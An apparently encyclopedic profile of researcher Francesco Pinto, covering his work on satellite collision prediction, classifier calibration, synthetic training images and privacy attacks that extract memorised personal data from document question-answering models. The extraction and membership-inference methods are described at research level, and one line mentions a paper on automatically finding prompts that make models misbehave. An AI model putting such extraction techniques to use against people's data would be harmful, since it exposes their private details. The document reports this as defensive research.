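# Francesco Pinto: career and research on reliable and private vision models

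## Education, doctorate and posts

Francesco Pinto is an Italian machine-learning researcher who works on the reliability, privacy and safety of models that process images. He took his doctorate at the University of Oxford, with a thesis dated Trinity term (summer) 2024, and was then a postdoctoral scholar at the University of Chicago in 2024-2025. He is known for RegMixup, a training method that makes image classifiers more accurate and better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and for a comparison of convolutional networks with Transformers, two leading vision network designs, in which neither was clearly more robust. He also led a study showing that models that answer questions about scanned documents can reveal personal details from their training documents. He did nearly all of this work with co-authors.

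### Milan and Oxford

Pinto studied computer science and engineering at the Politecnico di Milano. In his CV of early 2022, he lists a bachelor's degree from February 2017 and a master's from July 2019, both with full marks and honours. His master's thesis was on image inpainting (filling a missing region of a picture with plausible content) and its use for removing objects from a scene. In 2020 he published SECI-GAN, a conference paper on removing moving objects, with Andrea Romanoni, Matteo Matteucci and Philip Torr. In September 2019 he completed a piano diploma at the conservatory in Salerno and started at Oxford.

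There he joined the Department of Engineering Science as a doctoral student of Torr, Atılım Güneş Baydin and Victor Prisacariu. Puneet Dokania, a researcher at Oxford and at the autonomous-driving company FiveAI, advised him informally and became one of his most frequent co-authors. The European Space Agency (ESA) funded the doctorate.

Torr leads the Torr Vision Group, which began at Oxford Brookes University in 2005 and moved to the University of Oxford in 2013. The group started out in computer vision. Its members now describe their two areas of application as AI safety and AI for science, reasoning that many deep-learning techniques from vision carry over to other fields. Pinto's work has followed a similar path, from cleaning up images to testing whether models are trustworthy.

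### Satellite collisions

His first project with an outside partner was a research sprint on collisions in orbit, which ran from June to August 2020 at Frontier Development Lab Europe, a partnership between ESA, the company Trillium Technologies and the University of Oxford, with support from Google Cloud. More than 30,000 known objects circle the Earth, most of them debris, dead satellites and spent rocket bodies. *Kessler* (Acciarini, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) gives the speed of objects in low orbit as 28,000 km/h. One collision can release thousands of fragments, and each fragment can cause another collision. A runaway chain of such collisions is called Kessler syndrome, after Donald Kessler, the NASA scientist who described it with Burton Cour-Palais in 1978.

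The US Combined Space Operations Center warns satellite operators of possible collisions by projecting the paths of tracked objects several days ahead. When two objects look set to pass close to each other (a "conjunction"), the center sends the satellite's operator a conjunction data message with their predicted positions and velocities at the closest approach and the uncertainty of each. As new observations come in during the week, the center sends further messages, usually with smaller uncertainties. The operator has to decide whether to move the satellite a day or two before the closest approach.

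The team trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step, to predict the full contents and arrival time of the next message from all the messages so far, much as a language model predicts the next word. They chose this over sorting conjunctions into high and low risk, partly because the two kinds of event are so unequal in number and partly because a bare label is hard to interpret. They estimated the network's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same input many times with a random share of the network's units switched off and measures the spread of the answers. Pinto was first author of the workshop paper, *Towards Automated Satellite Conjunction Management with Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020). *Update on ESA's Space Safety Programme and its Cornerstone on Collision Avoidance*, which includes a later account of the sprint, puts the training set at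 about 15,000 past events.

The network became part of Kessler, an open-source Python library that Acciarini and colleagues presented at the European Conference on Space Debris in April 2021. The library also contains a simulator, which draws two objects at random from distributions based on real catalogues and moves them along their orbits. If they come close enough to trigger a warning, it simulates the radar measurements and the messages an operator would receive. The simulator defines a joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where x stands for hidden facts such as the objects' masses and orbits, and y for the messages. Running it produces synthetic messages. Bayesian inference starts from the messages and infers p(x|y), the distribution over the hidden facts that could have produced them.

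Synthetic messages are useful because real ones are sensitive. Before ESA released the first public collection for a competition, it removed the objects' identities, their full positions and velocities, and all absolute dates. But the quality of synthetic messages depends on the simulator, and the team used a fast, low-precision orbit model for the simulator's early development. Among other groups still working on the problem, Tok, Yağlıoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Early Prediction of Satellite Collision Probability Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model*, use a newer type of network to estimate the collision probability in the next message, particularly for satellites whose weak electric thrusters must start any manoeuvre early.

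### FiveAI, ETH Zurich and Google

Acciarini and colleagues wanted uncertainty estimates because a neural network can be very confident and wrong. Pinto worked on the same problem for road vehicles as a research intern at FiveAI, where he compared how well Transformers and convolutional networks estimate their own uncertainty in autonomous driving. His CV dates the internship "June–March 2021", which cannot be right. He more likely meant June 2021 to March 2022, since a June 2020 start would overlap with the satellite sprint and he describes the project in the present tense. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) covers the same subject and follows an early workshop version from 2021.

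By November 2022, when he gave a talk on that paper, Pinto was a visiting researcher in Fanny Yang's group at ETH Zurich. He, Yang, Amartya Sanyal and Yaxi Hu developed PILLAR, a method for training classifiers on private data with less loss of accuracy. He and Yang later wrote a 2025 conference paper with Javier Abad and Konstantin Donhauser on copyright protection for language models.

Pinto's work at Google led to his paper on extracting training data from document models, written with Nathalie Rauschmayr, Florian Tramèr, Torr and Federico Tombari. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute lists Google among his industrial collaborators, along with Meta, the BBC and Bosch, which owns FiveAI, but does not give his title or dates at Google.

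### The thesis

Pinto's thesis and later work rely on a few terms. An image classifier is a model that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "car", and gives each class a probability. Its confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. It learns from training data, which consists of images paired with the right answers. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. It is called covariate shift when only the inputs change and the task stays the same. Pinto's example is a classifier trained on photographs of dogs in daylight that then has to recognise dogs at night. An object from a class that was never in the training data is a harder case, because every answer the classifier can give is wrong, and the best it can do is give a low confidence that signals the problem. A vision-language model (VLM)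 takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can show it a scanned form and ask for the date on it.

In *Towards Uncertainty-Aware and Privacy Preserving Deep Learning*, Pinto (2024) begins with the problem that neural networks are opaque. Anyone with a network's parameters can compute its output exactly, but nobody can readily explain why it made a given prediction or what would make it fail. Because companies and institutions use these networks in medical diagnosis, hiring, mortgage decisions and satellite management, regulators are concerned and demand guarantees. Pinto focuses on two of their concerns, uncertainty and privacy. People who rely on a prediction need some measure of how far to trust it, especially under distribution shift, where accuracy drops but confidence may not. Privacy is a concern because malicious users can query a model and recover pieces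 of its training data, including phone numbers and addresses.

Five research chapters follow, each a lightly revised conference paper. The first three concern uncertainty and distribution shift, the last two privacy.

- *RegMixup* (2022), with Harry Yang, Ser-Nam Lim, Torr and Dokania, corrects a weakness in Mixup, a popular way of training classifiers on blends of two images.
- *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) disputes the belief that Transformers owe a superior reliability to self-attention, the component that lets them relate every part of an image to every other.
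- *Not Just Pretty Pictures* (2024), with Jianhao Yuan, Adam Davies and Torr, uses text-to-image generators to vary the style and setting of training pictures; this beat earlier ways of enlarging a training set, but fetching similar pictures from the generator's own training data worked better still.
- *PILLAR* (2024) uses a small amount of public data to make training under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on the influence of any single training example, less costly in accuracy.
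- *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (2024) tests whether models that answer questions about documents have memorised private details, and proposes a countermeasure.

Pinto's work on both reliability and privacy includes developing methods and testing existing models. RegMixup and PILLAR are methods, while in the comparison of architectures and the extraction study he and his co-authors test other people's models. He treats the two kinds of work as complementary, at least for privacy, because researchers need both defences and attacks that show whether those defences work.

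The demand for guarantees explains some chapters better than others. Differential privacy provides a strict guarantee, a proven bound on how reliably an attacker can tell whether a given example was in the training set. The uncertainty chapters offer only experimental evidence, which supports claims about the networks and datasets that Pinto and his colleagues tested but is weaker for untested conditions. Pinto calls the countermeasure in the document chapter heuristic. Regulation explains why the two subjects belong in one thesis, but he names no particular law or regulator in the abstract where he makes that argument, and he does not measure the results against any legal standard.

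Pinto gives unusually specific accounts of who did what in his joint work. He had the idea for the comparison of architectures and ran all the experiments, while Dokania helped with the writing. RegMixup's method came from discussions between Pinto and Dokania. Pinto conceived and led *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, and Yuan implemented and ran most of its experiments. For PILLAR, Pinto and Sanyal devised the method, Pinto ran the experiments, and Hu and Sanyal proved the theorems. In the document study, Pinto and Rauschmayr identified the problem, and Pinto devised the extraction technique.

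### Chicago and after

In 2024 Pinto moved to the University of Chicago's Data Science Institute as a postdoctoral scholar. He worked with Bo Li in the Secure Learning Lab on the safety of multimodal systems, which combine text with images or video. The institute lists the post as 2024-2025 and describes it in the past tense.

At the same time, he advised students in his old group at Oxford and at Lapis Labs at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which Adams (2024), in *Illinois CS students lead their own research at Lapis Labs*, describes as a student-run academic research group. Ron Arel and Andy Zhou set it up because more students wanted to do machine-learning research than the existing laboratories could take, and by August 2024 it had published 14 papers. Zhou is first author of a 2025 paper, with Pinto and Li among the co-authors, on automating the search for prompts that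 make a model misbehave.

Pinto's listed affiliation varies across his 2025 papers. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, a July preprint by Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), lists him as last author, at Illinois. It studies whether language models playing a character act on the beliefs they state. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025), from October, lists him at Chicago again and tests whether video generators have learned basic physics. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of safety and reliability tests for video models from November, also lists him at Chicago. Researchers often list the affiliation under which they did the work, so these listings are poor evidence of where he was employed when each paper came out.

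Pinto's documented career ends with his post at Chicago. His entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp listed nothing dated 2026 when its editors updated it on 5 February 2026. However, his co-author Pizzati had announced in January that the ICLR conference had accepted their paper *LikePhys*. Neither source gives a later post for Pinto.

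## Calibration and reliability of image classifiers

A hospital might let a classifier handle the scans it is confident about and send the rest to a doctor. This is safe only if the classifier's confidence in those predictions roughly matches their accuracy, a property called calibration. Pinto worked on calibration mostly between 2021 and 2024, usually with Torr and often with Dokania, who is the last author on four of the papers below.

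### Measuring calibration

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, give the standard definition. A classifier is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with confidence z, a fraction z are correct:

P(correct | confidence = z) = z

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. To estimate it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions.

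Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 80 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points, so if it makes no other predictions, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 10%. If it makes another 100 predictions at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the second bin has no gap and the ECE falls to 5%. ECE depends partly on where the bin boundaries are, and most of a network's predictions tend to be in the highest-confidence bins. Pinto's papers therefore often report adaptive ECE as well, which puts the same number of predictions in every bin.

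A classifier can be well calibrated and still perform badly. Pinto and colleagues give the example of a test set with 70 negative cases and 30 positive ones. A classifier that answers "negative" every time with 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it misses every positive case. Its confidence also doesn't help identify the mistakes, because it is the same for every case.

Misclassification detection is a separate task, in which a model should be less confident when it is wrong. One measure of this is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It is 100% if discarding predictions from least to most confident removes all the errors before any correct predictions, zero if confidence is no better than chance at identifying errors, and negative if the model tends to be more confident when wrong. In out-of-distribution detection, the model has to be less certain about inputs unlike its training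 data. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

All of Pinto's calibration results are for classifiers with a fixed list of classes, and the newest networks tested date from 2022. The numbers below do not apply to vision-language models, which answer in free text. For those models, researchers first have to decide what counts as confidence, such as the probability of the words the model produces or a percentage it gives when asked.

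### RegMixup

Ordinary training makes networks overconfident. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right class. The loss keeps shrinking as that probability approaches 100%, so training keeps pushing the network towards certainty even after it classifies every training image correctly.

Mixup, which Hongyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains on blends instead. It takes two training images, x₁ and x₂, with their labels, y₁ and y₂, and draws a number λ between 0 and 1:

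mixed image = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

mixed label = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

With λ = 0.7, mixing an image of a dog with an image of a car gives a picture in which the dog shows more strongly, labelled 70% dog and 30% car. λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. Most draws are close to 0.5 when α is large, but close to 0 or 1 when α is well below 1, so that one image dominates.

In practice Mixup works best with a small α, because half-and-half blends look nothing like the images in the test set. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) found in *RegMixup* that raising α from 0.1 to 20 cut a ResNet-50's validation accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 77.1% to 71.5%. So Mixup usually changes images only slightly. But the network still almost never trains on a clean image with a clean label, and it learns to make less confident predictions on all images. This reduces overconfidence,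 which can help calibration, but it hurts out-of-distribution detection because confidence also falls on familiar images. An earlier paper by Thulasidasan and colleagues, however, had concluded that Mixup's uncertainty estimates were reliable on unfamiliar data.

RegMixup puts the clean images back. For each image in a batch, it picks a partner from the same batch, blends the two, and adds the losses:

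loss = CE(clean image, clean label) + η · CE(mixed image, mixed label)

CE is cross-entropy, and η sets the weight of the second term. The team used η = 1. With clean images in the loss, strong blends do less damage, and the best α rose to 10 or 20. Most blends are then close to half and half. They resemble no real class, and their labels split the probability almost evenly between two classes. The network therefore learns to make confident predictions on ordinary images and uncertain ones on strange images.

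To check this, the team took 1,000 pairs of images from different classes and blended each pair in 20 proportions. A network with ordinary training was confident on nearly all the blends, while a Mixup network was uncertain on almost all of them. The RegMixup network was confident at both ends of the range and uncertain in between.

For the main experiments they trained two convolutional networks, WideResNet-28-10 and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They compared RegMixup with ordinary training, Mixup, several methods designed for uncertainty estimation, and AugMix, which trains on randomly distorted images. They also included deep ensembles, which average five separately trained networks at five times the cost. RegMixup takes about 1.5 times as long to train as an ordinary network and costs nothing extra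 in use. These are some of the results for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, as percentages averaged over five runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | AUROC, house numbers as unfamiliar images | Adaptive ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.14 | 76.60 | 96.00 | 2.27 |
| Mixup | 97.01 | 81.68 | 87.53 | 2.23 |
| RegMixup | 97.46 | 83.13 | 96.72 | 0.67 |
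| AugMix | 96.40 | 90.02 | 91.30 | 1.89 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.75 | 78.32 | 97.53 | 1.74 |

Mixup raised accuracy by nearly a point but lowered the AUROC by more than eight points. RegMixup kept the accuracy gain without the drop in AUROC. AugMix had a large lead on corrupted images, probably because its training distortions resemble the artificial corruptions in the test. On two newly collected test sets for CIFAR-10, where the shift is natural, RegMixup did better than AugMix.

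The ImageNet results are less impressive. RegMixup raised accuracy from 76.6% with ordinary training to 77.7%, against 77.2% for Mixup and 78.2% for the ensemble. The AUROC for unfamiliar images rose from 56.0% to 57.1%, still close to guessing. Mixup was also better calibrated than RegMixup on four of the five ImageNet test sets before the confidences were corrected, and on three afterward. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because networks misclassify them, every method's calibration error was above 40%. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that no method was best calibrated everywhere, though RegMixup came first in 12 of their 17 comparisons with corrected confidences. The case for RegMixup is strongest on the CIFAR datasets, particularly for someone who wants better out-of-distribution detection than Mixup offers without the extra computation of an ensemble.

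### Convolutional networks and Transformers

RegMixup changes how a network is trained without changing its architecture. In 2021 many researchers thought architecture mattered a great deal. Several papers had found Transformers more robust to distribution shift than convolutional networks (CNNs) and better at estimating their own uncertainty. The obvious explanation was self-attention, which CNNs lack. They process an image by combining information from small neighbouring patches.

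Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, made one of the more careful cases for this view. They objected that earlier studies had compared large Transformers with small CNNs, so they compared a Transformer called DeiT-S with a ResNet-50 of similar size and almost identical ImageNet accuracy (76.8% and 76.9%). Once the CNN used the Transformer's training recipe, the two resisted adversarial attacks (small, deliberate changes to an image) about equally well. But the Transformer still did better on shifted data. Changing other parts of the training had little effect on this advantage, which suggested that it came from the self-attention design.

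Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?*, replied that CNNs trained on enough data could be more robust than the Transformers of the time. Their full study the next year added ConvNeXt, a new CNN that uses many of the Transformers' design choices but has no self-attention. They compared 13 networks from two CNN families, BiT and ConvNeXt, and two Transformer families, ViT and Swin. In the main comparison, every network had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, a much smaller dataset. Some earlier studies had given only the Transformers this extra pre-training.

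Pinto and colleagues deliberately left each family's training recipe unchanged. They thought Bai and colleagues had weakened the Transformer by making the recipes alike, so the result was of limited use to someone choosing the best available model. As a result of this choice, their comparison cannot isolate the effect of self-attention, but it can show that a network without self-attention does just as well, and therefore that self-attention is not necessary for robustness.

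The strongest or largest member of each family gave these results, in per cent:

| Network | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on ImageNet-A | AUROC, unfamiliar images | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152x4 (CNN) | 78.16 | 9.38 | 29.93 | 80.07 | 67.00 |
| ConvNeXt-XL (CNN) | 86.58 | 2.38 | 7.54 | 90.04 | 74.37 |
| ViT-L/16 (Transformer) | 84.38 | 1.81 | 11.99 | 90.60 | 76.03 |
| Swin-L (Transformer) | 85.83 | 5.50 | 6.19 | 87.76 | 72.89 |

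ConvNeXt-XL was the most accurate, ViT-L/16 was slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images and misclassifications, and Swin-L was the best calibrated on ImageNet-A. Neither the convolutional nor the Transformer design was better overall, and the two Transformer families, ViT and Swin, differed from each other at least as much as from ConvNeXt.

A separate experiment tested whether self-attention helps a network use more than the easiest clue. The team joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, and trained networks to tell the two combinations apart, which either half was enough to do. Accuracy stayed above 95% for every network when the team randomised the photographs, but fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing, when it randomised the digits. All the networks, including the Transformers, had learned the digit and made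 little use of the photograph.

Some of the apparent gap in earlier work came from the choice of measure. Studies of out-of-distribution detection had often used the area under the precision-recall curve. When the two groups of images differ in size, this score depends on which group is labelled positive. With unfamiliar images as the positives, the smallest BiT network scored 23% and ViT-L/16 scored 65%. Swapping the labels raised the scores to 90% and 98%. The AUROC is the same under either labelling, at 65% for the BiT network and 91% for ViT-L/16. This gap is still large, but ConvNeXt closes it.

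The team prepared the test images in the same way for every network to avoid tuning on the test set, but this lowered BiT's results in the table. With the preparation recommended for each model, BiT-R152x4's accuracy rose from 78.2% to 84.5%, while the other families barely changed. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k had a larger effect. Without it, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell by about 17 points for ConvNeXt-B and 15 for Swin-B. The gap between these two networks was small either way, at 2.9 points with ImageNet-21k and 1.4 without.

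One doubtful finding in the paper is that ViT-L/16 had an ECE of only 3% but a PRR of −34% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renderings. The paper takes this as evidence that a well-calibrated network can still be more confident when it is wrong. But a low ECE means that accuracy rises roughly in step with confidence, so wrong answers should get lower confidence on average, unless nearly all the confidences are the same. The PRR scores on this dataset are also unstable. Preparing the images differently moved Swin-L's PRR from +37% to −25%, though its accuracy and ECE hardly changed. The example of the classifier that always answers "negative" is better support for the paper's general point than these numbers are.

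*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), which appeared a month before Pinto's full study, supports that study's main conclusion using a different approach. It identifies design elements that let CNNs match or beat Transformers on shifted data without self-attention. Bai and colleagues' result may well hold for the two networks they tested, but it does not extend to CNNs in general.

### Temperature scaling

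Calibration can also be improved after training. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts the logits s into probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the conversion:

p = softmax(s / T)

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the classifier's confidence is 88% at temperature T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. Changing T doesn't change the order of the classes, so the prediction stays the same. Researchers choose T on held-out data, and it is normally above 1 because networks are usually overconfident. A T above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction, including correct ones that were already underconfident.

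In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) choose a separate temperature for each image. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed description of its inputs, groups the classifier's features into one cluster per class. Misclassified images tend to lie far from the cluster centres. A second small network uses how well the image fits each cluster to set the temperature, low for typical images and high for doubtful ones. Both networks must be trained on held-out images, because the classifier is almost always right on its own training set and they would learn only to raise its confidence.

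The extra training usually takes less than a minute on one graphics card. For a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, ordinary temperature scaling cut the ECE from 5.76% to 3.76%, and the adaptive version cut it to 2.95%. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the two were almost equal, at 12.28% for the ordinary version and 12.17% for the adaptive one. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) cites the adaptive method.

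### Synthetic training images

Another way to handle distribution shift is to train the classifier on the conditions it will meet later. In *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make images of those conditions. For example, it could turn a photograph of an elephant into "a sketch of an elephant", or generate a new image from that prompt alone. They then trained the classifier on the original and generated images together.

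Their main test trained a classifier on one style of image, such as photographs, and measured its accuracy on others, such as cartoons and sketches. Across four benchmarks, a ResNet-50 averaged 54.8% with ordinary training and 55.9% with the best earlier method of altering training images. Editing the images with simple prompts raised the average to 61.0%. The prompts named the styles in the test, which may have inflated the gain. But on PACS, the benchmark with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, removing the tested style from the prompts lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

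Generating images from text alone often worked better than editing, so the team tested whether the generator was needed at all. They used the same prompts to search the huge collection of captioned web images that Stable Diffusion had learned from. In the version published at the ICML conference in 2024, these real images beat generated ones on one benchmark, OfficeHome (70.1% against 67.6%), but did slightly worse on PACS (82.9% against 83.7%) and worse on the other two benchmarks. They were also less effective than most of the generative methods at stopping classifiers from relying on misleading clues such as the background. The close results on PACS and OfficeHome suggest that much of the benefit there comes from access to more varied pictures, whether generated or not. Searching the collection is faster than generating images but needs more than 200 terabytes of storage, against about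 8 gigabytes for the generator.

### Calibration under attack

The shifts so far are accidental, but an attacker can also deliberately alter a classifier's confidence. Emde and colleagues made small changes to images that altered the confidence but not the predicted class. On ImageNet, an attack that could change pixels by less than 1% of their range raised a ResNet-50's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%. Monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack. In one of their examples, a lender that sets interest rates by a model's confidence could badly misjudge its risks even if no predictions changed.

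Emde and colleagues base their defence on randomised smoothing, an existing technique that classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the predictions. This technique gives a radius within which no change to the image can alter the combined prediction, along with upper and lower limits on the confidence. The researchers use these limits for single images to derive a limit on calibration across the whole test set.

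The worst-case Brier score is easy to calculate exactly for given confidence limits. The score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so it is highest when every correct prediction has the lowest confidence allowed and every wrong one the highest. The worst-case ECE is harder to find, because changing a confidence can also move the prediction into another bin. The team wrote the search as an optimisation problem and solved it approximately, so the ECE figure is an estimate and may be below the true worst case.

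They also fine-tuned classifiers on images altered to damage calibration. On CIFAR-10, at the largest attack radius they tested in training, this lowered the estimated worst-case calibration error from 56.4% to 47.1% at similar accuracy. On ImageNet the improvement was only one or two per cent. A worst-case error of 47% is far too high for anyone to rely on the classifier's confidences, so for now the method is mainly useful for measuring how vulnerable a classifier is.

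## What models reveal of their training data

Pinto's privacy research, from 2023 and 2024, consists of the document study he led at Google and two protections he developed with Fanny Yang's group. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, a co-author on the document study, had helped extract training text from language models in 2021.

### Extracting answers from document models

Document-based visual question answering (VQA) models learn from scans that may contain personal details. Someone who has one of those documents with the name missing could try asking the model for the name. *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this works.

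They used DocVQA, the standard dataset, which has about 40,000 training examples based on scans of letters, reports, tickets and other documents. The answer to each question is always written in the document, so the team could erase it by covering every occurrence with a white box. They then asked the training question again. They call an answer extractable if the model still gets it right:

f(I⁻ᵃ, Q) = a

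Here f is the model, Q the question, a the answer and I⁻ᵃ the image without the answer.

A model can give a right answer without having memorised it, because some organisations' names come up so often in DocVQA that it could guess them for a document it had never seen. The team therefore trained a second copy of each model without any of the test examples. They counted an erased answer as memorised if only the first model could supply it, and put it down to guessing if both could.

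The team drew about 5,400 candidate test examples at random and checked them by hand. They removed those where the white box had missed the answer and those where the answer could be worked out from the rest of the page, such as a total below a list of amounts, which left 4,654. They tested Donut (176 million parameters), two sizes of Pix2Struct (282 million and 1.3 billion) and PaLI-3 (5 billion), and stopped training each model early to avoid overfitting.

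At its highest training resolution, Donut had memorised 63 of the 4,654 answers, or 1.4%. As the resolution fell, the count rose to 109 (2.3%), 168 (3.6%) and 756 (16.2%). Donut probably memorises more at low resolution because, when the text is too blurred to read, memorising the answer is the easiest way to reduce its training loss. Low resolution also makes Donut less accurate, so 1.4% is the more realistic figure for a model in use.

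The memorised answers included people's names, travel destinations and ticket numbers, some of which appeared only once in the training data. PaLI-3 revealed no personally identifiable information (PII) at its highest resolution. Most of the erased answers it supplied came from general knowledge, such as what an acronym stands for. Its much broader pre-training may reduce memorisation, but the model also differs from the others in size and design.

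Because training is partly random, two models can differ by chance. To check for this, the team trained Donut and the smaller Pix2Struct on 50 random splits of the data, with each test example in the training set for 25 splits and left out for the other 25. They scored each example by the share of models trained on it that gave the erased answer, minus the share of models trained without it that did. Most of the answers they had counted as memorised were almost never extractable from models trained without them. But the scores ranged from 0 to 1, so the exact number of memorised answers in any one model depends somewhat on chance.

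The team also tested attackers who know less. Removing all the text from the image cut Donut's count from 63 to 26 and Pix2Struct's from about 94 to 27. Rewording the question reduced extraction more than rotating, shifting or brightening the image. Donut still supplied 4 memorised answers and Pix2Struct 21 when given the training question with an unrelated document, but no model supplied any when given the training document with an unrelated question. The question therefore matters more than the image, though an attacker usually needs something close to both.

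The team's defence, extraction blocking, adds a second version of each training example with the answer erased from the image and "ANSWER NOT PRESENT" as the correct reply. This cut memorised answers to 2 for Donut and to zero for the other models. It also raised the models' scores on ordinary questions by 1.2 to 3.4 points, on a 100-point measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Rewording users' questions or adding random digits to them was much less effective, leaving between 25 and 40 memorised answers in Donut and Pix2Struct and lowering scores by 1.9 to 13.8 points.

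Pinto and colleagues claim that extraction blocking reduces extractable PII to zero. The 2 answers left in Donut are consistent with this if neither is PII. But at two of the four brightness settings they tried, Donut with the defence still gave 6 memorised answers, including one that was PII.

They acknowledge that their attacker knows the exact training question and everything in the document except the answer. They call this a worst case but a plausible one, since driving licences and many forms have a fixed layout. They also warn that the defence might not stop a more sophisticated attack. It could also create a new leak, because if the model replies that an answer is missing, an attacker may take this as a sign that the document was in the training set.

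### Other attacks on document models

In his thesis, Pinto too broadly describes this work as the first analysis of how document question-answering systems memorise private information. Tito, Nguyen and colleagues had already run a similar test on invoices in *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering* (2023). They removed every trace of the issuing company's name and asked the model for it. The model was right 3.55% of the time for companies whose invoices it had trained on and 0.17% of the time for others.

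But the invoices in that test were new, from companies that appeared many times in the training data. The model could have learned to link a company's layout or logo to its name, which Pinto and his co-authors regard as generalisation. They call the invoice study concurrent work. Pinto's claim is better supported in the narrower sense that his team looked for individual answers from individual training documents and distinguished memorised answers from good guesses.

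In *Reconstructing training data from document understanding models*, Dentan, Paran and Shabou (2024) attacked document models that label and link fields rather than answer questions. They hid a field in a training document and searched for the text that best fitted the model's learned parameters. This recovered up to 4.1% of fields perfectly. Accuracy rose to 22.5% when they combined the attack with membership inference, which estimates whether an example was in the training data. When they searched in October 2023, they found no earlier privacy attacks on such models. Their attacker needs access to the model's parameters and must know the length of the missing text in tokens (words or parts of words), whereas Pinto's attacker only has to ask the model a question.

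Membership in a training set can itself be sensitive. If a company trains a model on its invoices, a competitor could use membership inference to find out who its suppliers are. *DOCMIA* (Nguyen, Kerkouche and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that tests whether a single document was in the training set. For each question about the document, the attack trains the model a little further on the right answer and measures how far the parameters move. They tend to move less for a document from the training set, because the model has already adapted to it. An attacker who can see only the model's answers first trains a substitute model to imitate it.

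Private content can also leak from documents that stay on their owners' computers. In federated learning, several organisations keep their own documents and train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates, or gradients. Hemo and colleagues showed in *Gradient Inversion of Multimodal Models* (2025) that an attacker can use these gradients and public templates to reconstruct private document content. Donut was one of the two models they attacked.

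The evidence on newer, general-purpose models is mixed. In *Lost in Modality* (2026), Tong, Sun and Nguyen tried six membership inference methods on four models from the DeepSeek-VL and InternVL families. When the training and comparison questions came from the same dataset, the AUROC was between 47% and 53%, about the same as guessing. One reason may be that large models usually go through huge datasets only a few times, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out. Pinto's team, by contrast, fine-tuned its models on a small dataset.

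The near-random scores are weak evidence that these models are safe. Tong and colleagues suspect that the pre-training data may also have included the comparison questions, which would hide any difference. Membership inference also does not measure extraction, so a model could reveal a few memorised names even if its average score on training examples looked normal. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2026) examines another kind of leak, the recovery of private training images from vision-language models.

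Researchers who study text models also have to separate memorisation from guessing. An email address, for instance, is often easy to guess from its owner's name. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Luo and colleagues that such cues inflate estimates of memorisation, and *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) proposes a test that controls for them. *TRAP* (2026), in a comparison similar to Pinto's, splits a dataset in half, trains a model on each half and uses each model as the reference for the other.

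### PILLAR and differential privacy

Extraction blocking has no proven guarantee like that of differential privacy. Formally, a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example, and any set Z of possible trained models,

P[A(S) ∈ Z] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ Z] + δ

With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so changing one person's example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%, plus δ, which is normally tiny. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and the guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows.

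The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the influence of each example on each training step and adds random noise. The noise lowers accuracy, and the more dimensions the data has, the more private examples the model needs to make up for it. *PILLAR* (Pinto, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of dimensions before private training starts. This requires a small set of public images similar to the private ones, such as scans that patients have agreed to share, but the images don't need labels.

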